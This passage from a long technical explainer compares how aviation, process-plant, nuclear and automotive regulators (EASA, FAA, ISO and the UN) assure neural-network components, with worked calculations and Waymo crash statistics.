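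The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants stricter limits. It told Halldale that systems are unsuitable on board aircraft if nobody can follow their processing and decisions, and that people must keep sole authority over decisions. A frozen network with good test results would not meet the demand that people be able to follow its processing and decisions.

Comments on the proposal closed in March 2026. As of September, EASA had not yet published its responses, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

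EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper in June and invited comments until 12 August. The draft extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and to "advanced automation", in which a person may supervise remotely or not at all. Because reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error, without labelled right answers, it has no direct equivalent of an error rate on test images. Developers therefore have to show that the training and test scenarios cover the operational design domain.

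*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the paper's opening chapters, describes two ways to supervise advanced automation. Either a person steps in when the system raises an alert, or a separate oversight system replaces the human supervisor. The second resembles a run-time monitor and has the same weakness if it depends on the same sensors as the automation.

The post also describes a proposed reward for a "net safety benefit". If a system demonstrably makes flying safer overall, EASA could lower its required assurance level by one, though never for the most catastrophic failures. This would be a considerable change because certification has traditionally considered only the harm a system does when it fails. It would also make the estimate of benefit safety-critical. A landing aid that prevents ten accidents and causes one has a strong case, but both figures are hard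 to establish before it enters service. EASA proposes letting systems gather experience in "shadow operations".

### The FAA and the finished model

The FAA prefers to learn from individual projects before writing general rules. Its 2024 roadmap distinguishes "learned" systems, whose models are frozen, from "learning" systems, which keep changing in service. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the first approvals will cover only learned systems, starting with low-criticality functions.

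The FAA also puts less weight on the development process than EASA does, and more on measurements of the model that will fly. It has described six characteristics to industry, and applicants are expected to set requirements for each. For a network that recommends cruising altitudes, they might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Characteristic | Possible requirement |
|---|---|
| Precision | On the development data, 99% of recommendations are within 500 ft of the right answer. |
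| Behaviour | The network gives no recommendation if the aircraft's weight is outside the range it was designed for. |
| Expected error | On new flights, the average error is below 200 ft. |
| Level of confidence | The figure for new flights holds with 95% confidence. |
| Sensitivity | A 1% error in the weight changes the recommendation by at most 300 ft. |
| Data completeness | The data include at least 100 flights for each combination of weight, temperature and wind. |

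The sensitivity requirement comes closest to predictability because it limits how much the output can change when the input changes slightly, even for inputs nobody has tested. Engineers can guarantee this limit for every input only by proving it, for example with a Lipschitz bound, because measuring sensitivity on a sample gives another statistical result.

Collins Aerospace's cruise-altitude adviser is the leading example of the FAA's approach. Collins and the FAA chose it because the pilot decides whether to follow its advice, which makes it only DAL D. Collins described the network's design, operating conditions, training data and test results. The company and the FAA then agreed on a means of compliance and recorded it in an issue paper, which the FAA uses to settle a new certification question for a particular project. The issue paper covers equipment approved under several of the FAA's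 minimum performance standards. The network had to meet the same assurance level as conventional software doing the same job.

The agreement shows that existing American procedures can accommodate a neural network, but it is weaker evidence about harder applications. A runway detector, unlike the adviser, has no conventional algorithm to compare it with, and the pilot has much less time to reject a bad output during a landing.

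The FAA has also explored, with NASA and industry, replacing detailed development rules with three "overarching properties". Intent means that the written description of the system's behaviour captures what people want. Correctness means that the system matches that description in foreseeable conditions. Innocuity means that any part of the system not required by the description causes no unacceptable harm.

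The overarching properties suit networks better than DO-178C does in one respect, because innocuity allows untraced parts if the developer can show they are harmless. This can be hard to show for a network like the tank controller. Its 58% command for a hot tank that is cooling fast came from training, and engineers would have to find such commands before they could argue that the commands are harmless. The properties give developers more freedom in choosing evidence, but developers still have to produce it.

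The FAA's roadmap calls for new methods only where existing ones are clearly insufficient. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), an American research report on work done between 2021 and 2024, recommends AI-specific standards and certification processes, and more research on real-time monitoring.

### The draft joint standard

The FAA and EASA both accept DO-178C for conventional software, so manufacturers can satisfy both regulators with one standard. A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards, is preparing a counterpart for machine learning, called ARP6983 in the US and ED-324 in Europe. It adopts learning assurance and the W-shaped process for developing the model, then applies the existing software and hardware standards to the finished model.

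*ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025) limits its first issue to offline supervised learning at DAL C or below and defers reinforcement learning to a second issue. The learned controllers at Yokkaichi and on InnoCube, both trained by reinforcement learning, would therefore fall outside the first issue even if they were used on aircraft.

The first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee was then aiming to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. An analysis of what reinforcement learning would need is due in mid-2027.

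For air traffic control, the August 2025 draft of the standard covers software up to SWAL 2, the second-strictest level, whereas Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper excludes learned components at both SWAL 1 and SWAL 2. A developer could therefore follow the standard at a level that EASA would not accept.

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA's more basic objection is that the draft concentrates on how developers build a model rather than on evaluating the result. A careful process can still produce a bad network, but tests of the finished network cover only a sample of its inputs. At DAL C and D, the two kinds of evidence can reasonably support each other. However, if the regulators demand different evidence, manufacturers may have to certify the same product twice.

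The committee's documents are also inconsistent about determinism. EUROCAE describes AI systems as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities", while the committee's 2025 presentation treats a deployed model as ordinary software, which is either correct or incorrect. The second description better fits a frozen model, whose output is repeatable.

### Process plants

IEC 61508, the general standard for industrial safety systems, has little on AI. Its 2010 edition lists AI in a table of software techniques, as a way of correcting faults, and does not recommend it for SIL 2 to 4. Developers may use a technique that the standard doesn't recommend, but they must justify the choice and get the assessor's agreement. The entry doesn't directly address a neural network used to detect danger. Such a network would have to meet the general software requirements, which assume that people specified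 and designed the program.

A technical report from 2024, ISO/IEC TR 5469, deals with AI in safety functions more fully. It sorts applications by the role of the AI, as these examples for the chemical tank show:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make its decisions | A network decides when to close the emergency steam valve |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but can't make its decisions | A network reports that a safety sensor may be failing |
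| B1 and B2 | Used only while developing the safety system | A network proposes test cases |
| C | Outside the safety system, but can affect it indirectly | A learned controller holds the tank at 80 °C |
| D | Outside the safety system and isolated from it | A network forecasts sales of the product |

It also puts AI technologies into three classes. Engineers can develop Class I technologies using existing safety standards. Class II technologies need additional methods, which engineers can identify. For Class III, nobody knows a sufficient set of methods. A very small network whose formulas engineers can all review might belong in Class I, whereas a large image-recognition network would not.

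Level C is the easiest place to use a learned controller, but its failures still count, because they determine how often the plant needs its safety system. In the earlier calculation, a control fault would overheat the tank once in ten years, and the safety system could fail once in 200 demands, which is SIL 2. Four years without a failure, as reported from Yokkaichi, would support only a claim of less than one failure in 16 months. With that rate, 0.75 per year, the calculation becomes

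0.75 × 0.1 × q = 1/20,000

and q is about 0.0007, or one failure in 1,500 demands. The safety system would then have to meet SIL 3. Operators could avoid this by gathering more evidence about the controller. IEC 61511 caps the benefit, however. Unless a controller meets the standard's requirements for safety systems, analysts may not assume that it fails dangerously less than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. The cap applies to conventional controllers too.

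TR 5469 only gives information. Its successor, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440, is designed to set requirements, with separate parts for guidance and examples.

### Nuclear regulators

In September 2024, the nuclear regulators of the US, the UK and Canada published a joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. They recommend judging a proposed use by how serious a failure would be and how much autonomy the AI has. Because engineers can hardly quantify how often an AI component will fail, the regulators advise designing the rest of the system to tolerate its failure. The paper offers principles and creates no new legal requirements.

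In the US, a learned component in a reactor trip system would have to meet the existing rules. A small frozen network could probably satisfy the timing guidance in BTP 7-21, because its running time is easy to bound. The rule on hidden defects shared by every channel is a bigger obstacle. Meeting it would probably require keeping a conventional system that can do the same job, which would leave little reason to add a network for a simple pressure or temperature limit. The case is better for a network that gives operators early warning of a problem and has no role in the trip.

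The British regulator sets goals, and the plant operator argues in a safety case that the design meets them. For computer-based protection systems, the regulator expects evidence of an excellent development process and independent checks of the finished product. This combines the kinds of evidence that EASA and the FAA emphasize. Independent testers could test a learned component extensively, but its developers would struggle to show that they had understood and reviewed its design as thoroughly as they would conventional code.

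Canada's regulator has approved software-based shutdown systems, but the engineers at Darlington could specify the required output for every input. No such specification exists for a network that recognizes patterns in camera images or vibration data. Since the joint paper was published, the Diablo Canyon reactor site in California has begun using a generative model to search plant documents, a very different task from protecting a reactor.

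### Which properties the rules secure

The aviation rules treat the four meanings of "deterministic" very differently from one another, and the plant rules have no agreed substitute for predictability:

| Rules | Repeatable output | Bounded response time | Bitwise reproducibility | Predictability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Supported by freezing the model and controlling its software | Secured by requirements for worst-case execution time | Not required; developers set a tolerance | Largely replaced by tests and statistical bounds within the operational design domain |
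| FAA practice | Supported by approving only learned systems at first | Secured by existing software rules | Not among the six characteristics | Largely replaced by measured error, confidence and sensitivity |
| Draft ED-324/ARP6983 | Supported by excluding learning in service | Secured by existing software and hardware standards | Not required if performance survives installation | Largely replaced by performance tests and data requirements |
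| Plant and reactor protection rules | Expected of the fixed safety program | Secured by response-time requirements and analysis | Not generally required | Secured by readable specifications and design review |

Freezing a model doesn't secure repeatable output by itself, because the order of addition must be fixed too.

A small network could meet the first two requirements as easily at DAL A as at DAL D. Predictability is the obstacle at DAL A, because testing can't provide enough statistical evidence to take its place.

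## Why are learned components allowed to drive cars but not to fly airliners?

By June 2026, driverless taxis from Waymo, Google's sister company, had covered 271.3 million miles on American streets. These cars use neural networks to recognize other road users, and a mistake can kill someone. European guidance keeps learned components out of aircraft functions where a failure would be that serious. A car's brakes and steering still run on software as conventional as an autopilot's, so the car industry isn't careless about software in general.

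### Brakes, steering and engine

An anti-lock brake computer compares the speed of each wheel with the speed of the car. If the car is travelling at 20 m/s and a wheel is turning at 14 m/s, the wheel is slipping by (20 − 14)/20 = 30%. If the slip limit were 20%, for example, the computer would release some brake pressure until the wheel sped up, then apply it again. It repeats the calculation every few milliseconds, and an engineer can work out the output for any pair of speeds.

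ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for electronic faults, covers these systems as well as steering and engine control. Developers list how each function could fail, grade the hazards from ASIL A to D, and derive requirements from them. Unwanted steering typically rates ASIL D, for which the standard highly recommends MC/DC testing. Developers also work out how long a fault can last before it becomes dangerous. If a faulty steering motor could push the car out of its lane in 0.3 seconds, the car must detect the fault and cut the motor's power before then.

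Several programs often share one computer, and the standard requires developers to show that a less critical program can't disturb a more critical one. Automotive operating systems therefore protect each program's memory, and designers usually run control tasks at fixed intervals with a time limit for each, much as they do on aircraft.

A self-driving car's software sends these controllers a desired path or speed. They carry it out with repeatable output and a bounded response time, whether or not a neural network chose it.

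### Hazards without faults

Nobody can write the driving software itself this way, because "pedestrian" is as hard to define in pixels as "runway". A rule such as "an upright shape between one and two metres tall" would include signposts but exclude a child who has fallen over.

ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, but a car can also kill someone when every part works as designed. In 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road. American investigators found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, the software discarded its record of her earlier movement, so it didn't predict that she would cross the car's path. Its designers had not considered pedestrians who cross the road outside a marked crossing.

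ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise without a fault. Developers sort driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. They deal with known hazards by redesigning the system or restricting its operational design domain, and search for unknown ones by driving and simulation. Developers can use statistics to estimate how many remain. Suppose test cars have met 50 kinds of hazard exactly once in a million miles. By the standard Good–Turing formula, the chance of meeting a new kind in the next mile is about 50 in a million, or one new kind every 20,000 miles.

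ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) applies both standards to AI in road vehicles. Developers following it derive safety requirements for the learned component, show that the training and test data are suitable, and keep monitoring the component in service. UL 4600, an American standard from 2020, covers the safety case for the whole vehicle. It lists many hazards and design problems that the safety case must address, but it sets no pass mark. It also calls for indicators that would reveal a false assumption. For example, if an assumption in the safety case is that the camera network misses one pedestrian in 10,000, the company could use the car's other sensors to count the misses.

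### The UN regulation

The UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted the first global regulations for fully driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026. They take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). One of the two legal texts, UN Regulation No. 185, covers the approval of cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles, as listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a database of vehicle rules. Countries that apply it recognize each other's approvals. The other, a parallel "global technical regulation", is open to countries outside that system, such as the US and China. Both countries have endorsed it, according to Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026). However, it has no force in the US unless the American regulator writes it into national rules.

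Manufacturers must run an audited safety management system, present a safety case, and report on the vehicles' performance in service. They must also test the driving system in simulation, on a track and on real roads, as GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) explains. The draft regulation adopted in January required the system to drive at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*.

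The law firm Sidley points out in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the draft sets no single performance metric for that requirement. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the working group, told the forum that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on pass/fail tests, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs. Two authorities could therefore reach different conclusions from the same evidence. The motoring federation FIA, in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), welcomes the rules but regards them as a beginning, not as final validation of the technology.

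### Modular and end-to-end designs

A modular driving system works in stages. Perception software, usually a set of neural networks, turns sensor data into a list of objects, such as "pedestrian, 31 m ahead, moving left at 1.4 m/s". Other software predicts how the objects will move and plans a path. Engineers can read the data passed between stages and check the plan against written rules.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which the driver-assistance company Mobileye published in 2017, is a set of such rules. One gives the smallest safe distance to the car in front:

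d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B)

Here v is the car's own speed and w is the speed of the car in front. The formula assumes that the car in front brakes with its maximum deceleration, B. The car behind accelerates at a for the response time, ρ, then brakes with deceleration b. (If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.) Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b = 5 and B = 8 m/s². The safe distance is then

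10 + 0.25 + 44.1 − 25 ≈ 29.4 m

Without the last term, the distance is 54.4 metres, the same as for a stationary obstacle in the earlier braking example. The rule is predictable, but it depends on its assumptions. If the car in front can brake at 10 m/s², the safe distance is 34.4 metres, and a car that keeps 29.4 metres is too close. RSS also can't protect a pedestrian who is missing from the list of objects.

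An end-to-end system uses one large network to turn camera images into a path or steering command. Tesla and the British company Wayve use this approach. Developers train the network largely on recordings of human driving, so they don't have to write a rule for every situation. Supporters also argue that a list of objects throws away useful information, such as whether a pedestrian is looking at a phone. The disadvantage is that engineers have less to inspect when something goes wrong:

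| After a car fails to brake for a pedestrian | Modular system | End-to-end network |
|---|---|---|
| Replaying the recorded images | Gives the same command if the networks are frozen and the arithmetic and message order are fixed | Gives the same command if the network is frozen and the arithmetic is fixed |
| Finding where the error began | Engineers can see whether the car missed the pedestrian or planned badly | Engineers have to alter the images and see which changes affect the command |
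| Explaining the error | Possible for written rules, but mostly not for the networks | Mostly not possible |
| Checking commands with RSS | Uses the existing list of objects | Needs a separate perception system |

Developers can add outputs to an end-to-end network that list the objects it has detected, but the list may include a pedestrian who had no effect on the network's steering.

### Replay and simulation

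Before releasing new software, developers run it on recordings of earlier drives. This works well for testing perception, because the recording contains everything the sensors measured, but less well for testing driving decisions. Suppose the recorded car held its speed, but the new software brakes at 4 m/s². After two seconds, the car would be 8 metres behind its recorded position, so the recorded images no longer match what its cameras would see. The driver behind it in the recording also doesn't react to the braking.

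Developers also test driving software in simulators, in which other road users can respond to the car. In *TeraSim* (2025), researchers tested the planning software of Autoware, an open-source driving system, in about 6,000 simulated drives. The planner crashed about four times per thousand miles, roughly 2,000 times as often as an average human driver. Errors in perception can't explain these crashes, because the simulator gave the planner perfect information about its surroundings. But the crash rate depends on how realistically the simulated drivers behave. According to UN News (2026), the new UN rules require manufacturers to show that their virtual test tools are credible.

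Varying outputs make such tests unreliable for checking whether a change has broken something. Suppose a company runs 1,000 simulated scenarios on every new version. In 20 of them the car only just avoids a collision, and small differences in timing or rounding make the same software pass each one only 90% of the time. An unchanged version fails two scenarios on average, and at least one in 88% of runs. If a new version fails three, engineers can't tell whether they have introduced a fault. They would need to run a scenario about 200 times on each version to tell whether its pass rate had really dropped from 90% to 80% or the difference was due to chance.

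Developers can make simulator runs repeatable by pausing the clock until every program has finished its step, and by keeping the random seeds and the arithmetic the same in every run. These runs don't show what happens when the car's real computer runs late, so developers also need tests with real timing.

### Crash rates

Driverless cars have now driven far enough for researchers to compare their crashes with those of human drivers. Waymo compares its crashes with police-reported crashes in the areas where it operates, excluding freeways, and adjusts for the districts where its cars drive most. For injuries, it also adds an estimate of unreported crashes.

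| Type of crash | Waymo, 271.3 million miles | Human drivers, same distance | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% (85–99%) |

The counts follow from the company's published percentages, and the intervals treat the human rates as exact.

These are the company's own comparisons, but an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, reached a similar result. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the reports of crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They counted 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles and compared them with 222 billion miles of human driving in the same areas. Waymo's crash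 rate was 0.32 times the human rate (95% interval 0.25 to 0.40). For injury crashes, the ratio was 0.19 (0.11 to 0.32).

About half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, so fewer people could get hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, calculates that empty cars account for about 42% of the apparent difference in how often a crash injures someone. Jang's data, which cover all operators, also show that driverless cars rarely hit the car in front. In the more serious rear-end crashes, their ratio of striking another car to being struck was 0.12 (0.05 to 0.23), compared with 1 for human drivers.

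The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so Teoh and colleagues caution that a lower crash rate doesn't by itself make a driverless car "safe". Human-driven cars are also older on average. An insurance study described in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) compared Waymo with the newest human-driven cars and found that Waymo had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims over 25.3 million miles.

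Deaths are too rare for the independent study to measure. At the human rate, 50 million miles would produce roughly one fatal crash, so Waymo's record of none proves little. All these figures also describe the whole system, including its laser scanners, maps and written rules, so they don't isolate the contribution of the neural networks. They can't be extended to other companies either, because those companies don't publish their driverless mileage, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

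### School buses and closed lanes

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. A programmer could write this rule in one line, but the software still has to recognize the bus and its signals. In October 2025, the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA (2025), began an investigation after a news report that a Waymo car had failed to stay stopped for a school bus. In December, Waymo issued a recall to update the software of 3,067 vehicles, according to NTSB investigators. They are also investigating further incidents in Austin in January 2026.

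In November 2026, NHTSA (2026) opened a second inquiry into whether the update had worked. Most of the reported incidents had happened after the update on 17 November 2025. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* notes that Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions. NHTSA is still looking for the cause and has not attributed the incidents to a learned component. If a network is responsible, the case illustrates the problem with retraining, because a correction that works on the known examples may not work for other buses.

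Recognition was more clearly the problem in June 2026, when Waymo recalled almost 4,000 cars. Their software failed to recognize construction zones and ramp closures on freeways, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026), and several cars in San Francisco and Phoenix drove into closed areas. As with the A320 fleet, all the recalled cars had the same weakness. California's motor vehicle department barred Waymo from the state's freeways at one point, calling its cars an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*.

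### Explaining the difference from aviation

A car can usually stop within seconds (four seconds from 20 m/s, braking at 5 m/s²), whereas an airliner over an ocean may have to fly for hours before it can land. This makes a monitor with a simple fallback much more useful in a car. But stopping in a freeway lane is dangerous, and software can choose the wrong fallback. In San Francisco in 2023, another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car run by the company Cruise. The car hit her and stopped, but then tried to pull over and dragged her along the road.

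The human baseline probably matters more. The data of Teoh and colleagues imply that human drivers in these cities are involved in a fatal crash about once in 45 million miles. By the formula for failure-free testing, a driverless fleet would need to drive about 136 million miles without a fatal crash to show that it does better. Waymo's cars drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026. Aviation's target for a catastrophic failure is less than one in a billion hours, and showing that a system meets it takes three billion hours without a failure. At an average of 25 mph, that is 75 billion miles, which would take Waymo's fleet about 370 years at its 2026 rate. Statistical evidence can therefore provide much of the assurance for cars that predictability provides for aircraft.

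The current level of safety also affects how much people stand to gain from a learned component. GHSA, the association of state road-safety officials, complains in *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people have expected driverless cars to be flawless while accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. Airliners are already so safe that a learned component has much less room to improve on existing systems.

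A single failure also does less harm in a car. At 25 mph, human drivers have about one fatal crash in 1.8 million hours. If a car crash kills one person and an airliner crash kills 200, an airliner can crash only about once in 360 million hours to cause the same number of deaths per hour. This explains a large part of aviation's stricter target. The lower harm per crash is less reassuring when a fleet of cars shares one program, because a bad update could cause many crashes on the same day.

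### The critics' case

Critics argue that the difference has more to do with law than with safety. In the US, carmakers certify their own vehicles. Federal standards cover equipment such as brakes and airbags, but not how well software drives. NHTSA doesn't approve designs before they go on sale, though it can investigate and require a recall afterwards. Some states, including California, require permits. The FAA, by contrast, has to approve an airliner's design before the plane carries passengers.

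The early history of driverless taxis supports the critics. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, and its cars covered only about 74,000 driverless miles that year. Human drivers would have averaged about a third of a police-reported crash over that distance. The statistics that now favour Waymo therefore didn't yet exist, and the public depended on the company's own tests and judgement. Companies still don't have to publish the mileage that outsiders need to calculate a crash rate. Philip Koopman, who led the writing of UL 4600, has long urged US regulators to require companies to follow the industry's own safety standards.

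Self-certification let American companies start before there was much public evidence, but it explains only part of the difference. UN Regulation No. 185 requires approval in advance and still allows learned drivers, based on a safety case and tests. And if the FAA let manufacturers certify their own aircraft, they would still have no practical way to test a neural network for three billion hours.
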